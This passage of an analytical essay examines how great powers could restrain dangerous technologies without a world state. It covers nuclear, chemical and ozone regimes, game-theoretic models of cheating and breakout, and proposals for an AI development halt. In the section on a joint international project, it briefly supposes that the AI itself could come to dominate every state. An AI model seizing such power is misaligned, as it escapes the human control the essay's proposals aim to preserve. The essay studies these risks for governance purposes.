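Craig thinks there was no chance of Stalin accepting Baruch's plan, and that Stalin would have rejected the consultants' version too. Craig also doubts that Washington was sincere by then. News of Soviet atomic spying had made the White House unwilling to risk giving up the bomb, and he thinks Truman turned to Baruch largely to avoid blame for the failure. Wu's less cynical explanation is that senators, who would have to approve any treaty, trusted Baruch.

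Wu is more open to the possibility of a deal, at least on the veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases Moscow had in mind, since voting inside a technical agency was much less sensitive than the veto. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility for the missed opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned, so his successors deserve at least part of the blame.

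The Soviet evidence mostly supports Craig. Stalin began a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, before either side had a plan. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The cables are weaker evidence. Most date from the last months of 1946, after Baruch had made the veto an issue, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a milder offer. But a milder offer would still have required him to stop the program and open Soviet territory while the United States had the only bombs. Better diplomacy might have narrowed the dispute, but it seems unlikely to have produced a treaty.

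### Three authorities that exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, uses the arrangement that the 1946 consultants advised against, in which countries own the plants and the agency inspects them. Most countries without nuclear weapons must let it check all their nuclear material, but the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes need not. When a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can cut off technical help and report the country to the Security Council. If the board recommends it, the member states can also suspend the country's privileges by a two-thirds vote. But the agency cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a site.

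South Africa was one of the agency's successes. The country secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. After the government revealed the bombs in 1993, inspectors checked its records and materials and found no sign that it had kept any. North Korea was a failure because the great powers did not stop its nuclear program, despite more than a decade's warning from the agency. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council the next year. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017.

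In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days after that. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then restricted inspections, and by November the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months. Countries had responded with force, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted in 1946, but the response left inspectors knowing less about the material than before.

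The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began work in 1997 and has 193 members. Its staff monitor the destruction of weapons and inspect chemical plants. Any member may ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none had done so by 2025. The members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and refer the case to the UN.

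The greatest success of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 metric tons in all, by July 2023. Russia and the United States had held more than nine-tenths of this, so great powers can give up a whole class of weapons under international inspection. The organization's worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tons. Syrian forces still attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin in 2017, killing about 90 people, and the members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Syria's new government let inspectors return in 2025, with over a hundred suspected sites to check. The organization has had little power over Russia. Members have voted Russia off the executive council but could not hold it accountable for the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in the English city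 of Salisbury.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has a small secretariat and no inspectors, and countries report their own production. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund pays much of poorer countries' cost of complying. A committee deals with members that miss their targets, usually by agreeing on a plan with them and offering help. In serious cases, the members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights.

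Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers. But in 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tons since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists later traced about half of the increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again by 2019. In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The treaty now also limits the chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators, because they warm the climate. In 2026 most rich countries can use no more than 60 percent of their baseline amount.

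### Does coercing a great power take a world state?

Craig objects to Deudney's union on the grounds that a body able to disarm great powers would effectively be a state. His objection also applies to an authority limited to one technology. He is probably right if the authority has to coerce states itself, because no state could hold an authority that strong to its mandate.

One-worlders who fear a world state, such as Deudney, reject this conclusion. The Acheson-Lilienthal report offers them an alternative in which an authority controls an ingredient that every program needs and warns of violations, while national governments decide how to respond. The authority therefore never needs to be stronger than a great power.

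Early warning helps because it allows governments to act while coercion still risks fairly little harm. Suppose coercion would prevent harm of 50 but carry a 10 percent chance of war. If the cheat already has the weapon, a war would do harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100 and coercion is not worthwhile. A year earlier, a war would do harm of only 200, so the expected harm is 20 and coercion is worthwhile.

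In 1946 this reasoning applied to every country except the United States. It applies much less well to today's great powers, which already have nuclear weapons. If one of them began building a new, forbidden weapon, a war to stop it would be disastrous from the first day, even if the others detected the violation early. They could still impose sanctions or restart their own programs, but the agreement would hold only if these threats were enough to discourage cheating. A limited authority can make such threats more effective by detecting violations early, but it cannot replace them.

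The experience of the three existing bodies fits this division. None has forced a great power to give up something it badly wanted. Great powers destroyed their chemical weapons because the weapons had little military use, and gave up CFCs once they had substitutes. This record supports Craig on coercion, but also shows that an authority with no army can verify restraint that great powers have already accepted.

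### Conditions that favor a limited authority

Four features of a technology make this easier.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Ore is common, but bomb-grade material is hard to make | Many ingredients have ordinary uses | Ingredients are common |
| Visible facilities | Reactors are easy to find, small enrichment plants much less so | Hard to tell from ordinary chemical plants | Air samples reveal large emissions |
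| Slow breakout | Years from nothing, weeks from a large enriched stockpile | Probably weeks or months | Harm builds up over decades |
| Low civilian value | Reactors are valuable | Ingredients are valuable | Low once substitutes exist |

If a technology depends on a *scarce input*, an authority can control that input instead of a whole economy. *Visible facilities* let it find violations without searching homes and offices. When *breakout is slow*, governments have time to consult. American officials estimated that under its 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, but by 2023 it would have needed only about twelve days. Inspectors who visit once a month could easily miss a twelve-day program. When the technology has *low civilian value*, a ban sacrifices little and nobody has a lawful reason to own the forbidden equipment.

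Craig's side has the better case where these features are missing. If the ingredients are cheap, the workshops are small and breakout is quick, the authority has to search almost everywhere and act before governments can meet, so it would need broad police powers and forces ready to use. If the technology also has valuable civilian uses, controlling it means deciding who may run much of the economy.

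Chemical weapons show the risk of relying too heavily on technical features. Controlling them looks difficult on nearly every count, yet Russia and the United States destroyed everything they declared. The two governments had little desire to keep the weapons, and that mattered more than the technical difficulties. A scarce input can help governments keep an agreement, but it doesn't make them want one.

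### Can a limited authority stay limited?

The Authority proposed in 1946 would have faced constant pressure to grow. Barnard and colleagues expected discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, so the Authority would need a way to take over activities that countries had previously run. It would have to decide which mines to open and what to do with the electricity from its reactors. To stay ahead of cheats, it would also study atomic explosives, which nobody else could lawfully do. Baruch told the Commission he hoped that success with the bomb would lead to control of other weapons.

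Limited authorities tend to take on more subjects. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 partly to prevent another war between France and Germany, developed into the European Union. The Montreal Protocol covered eight chemicals at first and now covers about a hundred. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds even a great power that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

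But none of these bodies acquired an army as it grew, and their members could still refuse or leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. The Authority of 1946 would have been more dangerous than any of them, since its staff would have controlled all the world's bomb material. The main safeguard was that its plants would have stood on national territory with hardly any guards. A country could have seized them to stop the Authority from becoming a government, but also to build a bomb.

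## Agreements that hold without a common enforcer

A limited authority can report that a great power is cheating, but other governments have to punish it. In a self-enforcing agreement, they do this with no authority above them. Each party keeps its promise because it expects to lose more from the others' response than it would gain by cheating. If great powers can bind one another this way, premise 4 is false, because a state can punish a cheater without being stronger than it. Premise 3 then holds only in a weak form, because the "someone" who enforces a promise may be the state it was made to.

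### Restraint in a repeated game

Hobbes's doubts about promises concern a single exchange. Rival states deal with each other year after year, so a state that cheats now faces the consequences later.

Suppose two states play the Prisoner's Dilemma once a year. As before, *T* is what a state gets from cheating alone, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from mutual racing, with *T* larger than *R* and *R* larger than *P*. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to next year relative to this one, so a δ of 0.9 means that next year counts nine-tenths as much. Each state holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever. A cheat gains *T* − *R* in the first year but loses *R* − *P* in every later year. Restraint holds if

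δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

Suppose a state gets 5 a year from cheating while the other side complies (*T*), 3 when both comply (*R*) and 1 when both cheat (*P*). If cheating once ends the agreement for good, the state does at least as well by complying as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

This assumes that the other side always notices. If it detects cheating with probability *q* each year, the condition becomes

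δ*q*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*).

The condition is the same whether a state cheats once or keeps cheating until it is caught. The threshold rises as detection gets worse or the gain from cheating grows.

| Chance of detection each year | Lowest δ if *T* = 5 | Lowest δ if *T* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A leader who has a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, and cares only about what happens before then, has a δ of at most 0.8. With *T* at 5, that leader might keep the agreement if rivals detected half of all cheating, but not if they detected only a fifth. Faster responses also help. If rivals can respond within a month, the cheat has its advantage for only a month, and a yearly δ of 0.8 is equivalent to a monthly δ of 0.98.

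These conditions make lasting restraint possible but do not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, both will race. Repetition makes it less risky to try restraint first, because a state that finds its rival racing can start racing itself the next year. If δ is 0.9 and *S*, the value of holding back while the other arms, is 0, trying restraint is better than racing from the start when the rival is at least 6 percent likely to reciprocate. If one year of being cheated is a disaster, with *S* at −97, the rival must be at least 86 percent likely to reciprocate.

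The threat of racing also deters only states that prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players earn more per round when both are reckless than when both are careful, and only the accumulating risk of disaster makes this a dilemma. Over a whole game, two players who are always careful can expect to earn 59 each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Restraint is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster over the game is above about 13 percent.

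In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing and did so on September 1, 1961. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April, so cheating gave the Soviets a lead of several months in atmospheric testing.

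The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses survived a breach. American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the treaty did not allow, years before it could have worked. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, though no authority made it do so. But this kind of cheating is about the easiest to deter, because such a radar takes years to build in plain view.

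### Cooperation without a hegemon

In the 1970s many scholars believed that an open world economy needed a hegemon to make and enforce its rules, and they expected cooperation to break down as American predominance declined. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued instead that international institutions can outlast the hegemon that helped create them, because governments find them useful. Institutions give governments information about one another's behavior, make each new bargain easier to negotiate, and connect bargains so that a state known for cheating on one will find it harder to make others. In terms of the repeated game, they raise *q* and increase what a state loses if it is caught.

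Keohane's evidence came from trade, money and oil, mostly among rich countries allied with the United States. When a country breaks a tariff agreement, its partners lose some exports and can retaliate next year, whereas a broken arms agreement may leave them unable to retaliate. His theory is also better at explaining how institutions survive than how rivals with no hegemon would create them. His work is good evidence against the general claim that cooperation needs an enforcer, but much weaker evidence about dangerous weapons.

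The economist Scott Barrett is more pessimistic, even about ordinary treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that any of them could leave. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. If two countries cut together, each would lose 2, but if three did, each would gain 2. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the country that left would lose its gain. A fourth country has no reason to join, since it already gains 12 without cutting and would gain only 6 as a member. The treaty stops at three members, although every country would gain 390 if all of them cut.

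By the same reasoning, if each cut were worth only 0.11 to every country, a treaty would have 91 members. But each country would then gain only 1 even if every country cooperated. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members when cooperation achieves little, but usually has few when cooperation would achieve a lot.

Governments can also get more countries to join a treaty by asking less of them. More than a hundred countries signed the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

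Barrett's result is less discouraging if only a few states can build the technology. If only three can, a treaty among those three is complete. The result becomes a serious problem once thirty countries can build the technology and each hopes the others will hold back so that it doesn't have to.

Barrett also insists that states must have reason to carry out the punishments they threaten. A threat to race forever often isn't credible, because after a breach both sides would do better to forgive and start again, and a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear. A shorter punishment is easier to believe. With *T* at 5, δ at 0.9 and certain detection, the threat of two years of racing is enough to deter a breach. Threats to retaliate are more credible in arms control than in pollution control, because a state protects itself by rearming after a breach but not by polluting in protest.

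Barrett later found a more hopeful case, in which countries know exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country has good reason to do its share as long as the others do theirs. In experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually avoided disaster when they knew where the threshold was and usually failed when they did not. Builders of a new technology are unlikely to know where its threshold for catastrophe is.

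### When one successful cheat ends the game

In the repeated game, the victim of cheating can always punish it later. Some technologies might give the cheat a victory so complete that nobody could. Write *V* for the value of such a victory, *R* for continued restraint and *C* for being caught and stopped. Cheating then pays if the chance of success is greater than

(*R* − *C*) / (*V* − *C*).

With *V* at 100, *R* at 60 and *C* at 20, that is 50 percent. Patience no longer matters much. The main question is whether a secret project can finish before anyone stops it, which is the problem of breakout.

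The chance of escaping notice depends on how long the project takes and how likely the others are to find it each month.

| Length of secret project | Escapes notice at 5% monthly detection | Escapes notice at 10% monthly detection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 53% |
| 12 months | 54% | 28% |
| 24 months | 29% | 8% |

A twelve-month project is worth attempting if the chance of detection is 5 percent a month, but not if it is 10 percent. If the cheat can finish in six months, a 10 percent monthly chance no longer deters it. So slowing a project down can be as useful as improving inspections.

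Real detection rates are hard to know. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, and assumes a similar rate for secret enrichment. Cheating would be unwise with only a 10 percent chance of escaping detection, but the assumption about secret enrichment is generous because undeclared plants are much harder to find. For AI, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make forbidden training runs extremely hard to hide, while *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that even a site with 100,000 advanced chips could not be ruled out with full confidence.

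The table's figures hold only if the other parties can always stop a project once they detect it. If they need three months to act, a twelve-month project has to stay hidden for only nine months, and with a 10 percent chance of detection each month, its chance of success rises from 28 to 39 percent. If they need six months, it rises to 53 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile.

They must also be willing to respond. At 10 percent monthly detection, cheating with a twelve-month project is worthwhile unless the others would stop at least 70 percent of the projects they discover. Governments that fear war with a nuclear power may well act less often than that. If they impose only mild sanctions, so that *C* is 50, a 20 percent chance of success is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

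If one state cheats, the others may be able to stop it by sabotaging its project, or deny it a victory by quickly building the same technology. Neither response requires a power superior to every state. But if only an attack would work, and the attack would start a nuclear war, premise 4 regains much of its force.

### Weapons that nobody has built yet

States can keep a cheat from winning outright by staying ready to rebuild the forbidden weapon. In his 1962 essay *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that disarmament removes weapons but not the knowledge and industry needed to make new ones. Disarmed states would therefore still deter one another, because each would know that starting a war or rearming would lead its rivals to rearm. He thought such a world could be stable only if a head start in rearming gave little advantage, and that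 governments would have to design disarmament with this in mind.

A world authority would not remove the problem. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) asked whether its threats would be credible and whether its own forces might face a surprise attack.

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, made the ability to rearm the basis of a plan for nuclear disarmament. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he had argued that people could put more time between themselves and annihilation. McFarlane (1984), in a review of Schell's *The Abolition*, explains that if states separated warheads from missiles, they would have to put them back together before they could fight a nuclear war, and if they dismantled the warheads, they would have to build new ones. Knowledge of the bomb would remain, but the delay could grow from minutes to months.

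In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell argued that this delay would not end deterrence. If a state broke the agreement, its rivals would rearm too, so it would gain nothing. He wanted a way to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, which he thought the world had almost no interest in founding. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that countries would keep the agreement without a world police force because they knew nobody would gain if it collapsed. According to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, the plan began with a freeze on arsenals, followed by an abolition agreement and then defenses. Schell still hoped national sovereignty would eventually end, but he no longer thought disarmament had to wait for that.

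Schell later accepted the fact behind premise 4 but rejected its conclusion. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if Russia violated the agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. He thought this showed how much abolition depends on agreement among the great powers. Deudney's recessed deterrent relies on the same threat of rearmament, but he would add a union and constitutional restraints.

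Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist and former chief scientific adviser to his government on defense, dismissed the book in a review. A reader complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Zuckerman had ignored the book's central idea, that states able to rearm in about a month would not need actual weapons to deter an attack. Zuckerman replied that no country could rebuild its nuclear weapons that quickly after getting rid of them all, and that the nuclear powers would not disarm anyway.

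Later experience partly supports him about the speed. *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford, 2010) describes how the United States struggled in the early 2000s to remake a special material for an existing warhead because it had stopped producing the material. Ford, who had worked on arms control in the American government, also expects democracies to neglect an expensive program for weapons they do not have. Dictatorships might find it easier to stay ready, which would give an advantage to the states that others trust least.

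### The race to rearm

A world without nuclear weapons might be dangerous even if every state could rebuild them quickly. Schelling (2009) returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, when several former American officials were campaigning for abolition. He noted that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator's freezer or at the bottom of a well. He expected responsible governments to keep material available for an emergency and to assume that others had done the same.

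In a serious crisis, each government would then hurry to rearm before its rivals. The first to finish might attack the others' weapons facilities, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in. Every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, and Schelling called this "a nervous world". He suggested that rivals might instead agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection, but he did not sound confident that they would.

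As in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the danger depends on how much harm a government would suffer if its rival finished first. If that harm were 100 and the harm of rebuilding unnecessarily were 2, the government would do better to start rebuilding once it put the chance that its rival had started above 2 percent. If its facilities could survive an attack and the harm of finishing second were only 10, the threshold would be 20 percent.

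New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* adds that a state expecting to rebuild more slowly than its rival would have to start earlier in a crisis. States could reduce the danger of rebuilding second by spreading their facilities over many protected sites, but inspectors would then have more sites to watch. Missile defenses give the victims of cheating more time to rearm, but can protect the cheat from the victims' response. Once one state began to rebuild, others outside the dispute might follow.

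The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that Schelling exaggerates the temptation to rearm. It argues that governments would weigh the consequences first, and that the great powers would never have disarmed unless their relations had already improved. This is persuasive about the years just after disarmament, but relations can worsen again over several decades, and the agreement would then be harder to keep.

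Schelling preferred to keep some nuclear weapons. He thought mutual deterrence and the taboo against using them had worked better than experts in the early Cold War would have believed possible. If he is right, great powers without a common enforcer can restrain the *use* of a weapon more safely than they can ban its *possession*. Restraining use would help little with a technology that could cause a catastrophe as soon as somebody develops it.

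### Does a final winner defeat cooperation?

Some critics of a proposed pause in AI development argue that repeated games are the wrong model for such technologies. A state that cheated in the nuclear age still had to deal with its rivals, but the first state to build a superintelligent machine might gain an advantage that kept growing until its rivals could neither catch up nor punish it. The critics conclude that threats would no longer sustain cooperation, and that every state should race now because it must expect the others to cheat.

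The critics are wrong that cooperation requires some chance that the game will continue forever. A game with a 5 percent chance of ending each year is certain to end eventually, but players who otherwise care equally about every year still have a δ of 0.95, which is enough for restraint in most of the cases above. Cooperation does unravel if everyone knows the last round in advance, but nobody knows such a date for superintelligence. If both sides knew that the decisive moment would come in year ten, neither could punish the other afterward for cheating that year, so both would cheat. Then neither would have anything to lose by cheating in year nine, and so on back to the present.

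The critics' stronger point is that a player can end this game by winning it. This defeats cooperation when victory would be final, the cheater is likely enough to finish before others can detect the project and respond, and the prize is worth more than restraint even after allowing for the risk of failure. In the breakout example, a twelve-month project with a 5 percent chance of detection each month meets all three conditions. At 10 percent, if others reliably respond, victory would still be final but the gamble would no longer be worth taking.

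Winning is also worth less if the technology might destroy the winner. If the chance of destruction were 30 percent, and that outcome were worth 0, the expected value of winning would fall from 100 to 70, and cheating would be better than restraint only if it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. If the chance were 40 percent, winning would be worth no more than restraint, so cheating would never be the better choice.

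The critics answer that nobody can know these probabilities, so a state should choose the action whose worst-case regret is smallest. They think this favors racing, because a state that paused might miss a decisive victory. But if victory is worth 100, restraint 60, defeat 0 and a shared catastrophe −1,000, the greatest regret from pausing is 100, the difference between victory and defeat. The greatest regret from racing is 1,060, because the race might end in a catastrophe that mutual restraint would have avoided, so with these values a state following the critics' rule would pause.

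Game theorists have reached similar conclusions without assuming an enforcer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Both race if they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, and both pause if the catastrophe is bad enough. In between, either mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, or the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, much like the Stag Hunt, in which a state holds back if it believes its rival will.

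The game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also has a final end, but it is a disaster that ruins both players. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and the risk of disaster rises as the leader gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last at intermediate levels. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

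## Restraining advanced AI among great powers

Several proposals aim to stop great powers from racing to build superintelligence. They differ over who would set the limits, look for violations and punish violators. A violation by the United States or China is the hardest case for every proposal, because these two countries lead in AI and have nuclear weapons.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

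The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles that would stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The halt might last decades. They fear a superintelligence built with present methods would destroy humanity, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify the halt.

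An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every new decision would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body that did the daily work. The council could also amend the treaty for all the other members without asking them.

The treaty would limit training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities, according to how many arithmetic operations it takes.

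| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Companies had already passed the upper limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They also set a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, since anyone can already download many of the largest ones and no government could recall the copies.

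To enforce these limits, the treaty would control the specialized chips that training requires. Within 120 days, members would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and move it to a monitored site if necessary. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models. Inspectors would use cameras and electricity measurements to check that nobody was training a forbidden model, and could rerun some of the declared work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

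The treaty would also monitor chip factories and ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty and probably the hardest to verify. To enforce it, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to watch. But they estimate that millions of people have a basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention.

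A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. The council could then order an inspection, demand that the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and bombing AI facilities. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take these actions alone, against another member or an outsider.

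### When a council member cheats

If China or the United States broke the treaty, it could use its place on the council to block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had done anything wrong. The veto in the UN Security Council has the same weakness, and smaller countries would have the same reason to resent this arrangement.

The draft treaty avoids the veto by not relying on the council. The United States and China would each verify compliance with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Either could then act against the other without the council's permission. Although the treaty would create an international organization, the final sanction against either country would be an attack by the other.

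The draft includes rules meant to make such an attack less likely to start a war. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. That promise matters most for the government that was attacked, which is also the least likely to keep it because it has just broken the treaty and lost a data center.

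The rules could still help by convincing the target that the attack had a limited aim. If that halved the chance of war, it would also halve the expected harm of an attack, and a threat to attack would be believable against more projects. But a state could use a weak suspicion as a pretext for crippling its rival's AI industry. The council is supposed to review each attack afterward, though the attacker could veto its verdict.

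Withdrawal raises a similar problem. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or destroy its large groups of chips, and it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. The council could probably enforce these terms on a small country, but nobody could make the United States or China give up its chips without a war.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger measure that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. A country could then punish its rival severely without firing a missile. But it could also use the switch in an unrelated quarrel, say over Taiwan, and each country would have a strong motive to find and disable the switches on its own soil. A less drastic option is to make chips that stop working unless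 several countries keep renewing their licenses. A state planning to cheat would first have to secretly stockpile unlocked chips.

### Sabotage, a joint project or an inspection agency

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different approach in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they think the fear of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position because data centers are fairly easy to attack, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing with rivals economically and militarily.

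This approach needs no treaty, which is a great advantage when governments will not sign one. But each state has to guess which projects its rivals will tolerate, and sabotage may only slow a project. Suppose a project needs two years of work and each attack destroys six months of progress. With one attack a year, the project still finishes in three years. To stop it permanently, the rival has to attack every six months, and each attack could start a war.

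In April 2025 MIRI argued that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) later objected more broadly that some powerful people want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to MIRI's own draft treaty, which relies on much the same threat. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The treaty's advantage is that it would define what is prohibited and send inspectors to check for violations, so fewer attacks would result from mistakes.

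Others have proposed a joint international project that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI, much like the international monopoly on dangerous nuclear plants that the United States proposed in 1946. This would leave no rival projects to race against. But a country that seized a nuclear plant in the 1940s would still have needed months to make a bomb, whereas a country that seized the joint project's computers might have the world's most powerful AI that day. A spy could also steal a copy without seizing the computers. The members could encrypt the models and divide the keys among themselves, but this would protect them only while nobody was running the models.

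A joint project could also become too strong for its founders to control. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, whoever ran the project, or the AI itself, could dominate every state. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a singleton. A joint project would also do little about the danger that worries MIRI most, because an AI that nobody knows how to control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a national one. Scher and colleagues would consider a globally monitored project only as part of the conditions for ending the halt.

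The most familiar proposal is an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already expressed support for one by 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft treaty, proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Permanent inspectors would be useful under almost any arrangement. But an exact copy of the IAEA would leave punishment to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes, and would inspect most closely the countries least able to build superintelligence.

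| Proposal | Who decides | Who detects | Who punishes | If the United States or China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The two countries jointly | Inspectors and both countries' intelligence services | The council, or any member alone | The cheat blocks the council, so its rival has to act alone |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state for itself | Intelligence services | Any rival able to attack the project | Its rival attacks or lets the project go ahead |
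| Joint project | The project's governing board | Project staff and members' intelligence services | The member states | It may be able to seize or copy the most advanced AI |
| Inspection agency | The agency's board | The agency's inspectors | The Security Council | It vetoes any penalty |

Under every proposal, if one great power cheats, the other has to decide whether to confront it. The proposals differ mainly in how much the other power would know by then and how much time it would have left to act.

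### How AI's features affect the answer

The best reason to think governments could control AI is that only a few companies supply the chips it needs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of those chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could watch a small number of factories. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

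This concentration gives the United States more power than China to enforce an agreement. Most of the key companies are in the United States or friendly countries, so Washington can threaten to cut off China's supply much more easily than Beijing can threaten Washington's. That threat will weaken as China builds its own supply chain. Controlling the supply works best against countries other than these two. In November 2025 MIRI argued that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud computing would not need every country to join. This is plausible if the coalition includes both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement the next country would catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years, whereas a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone.

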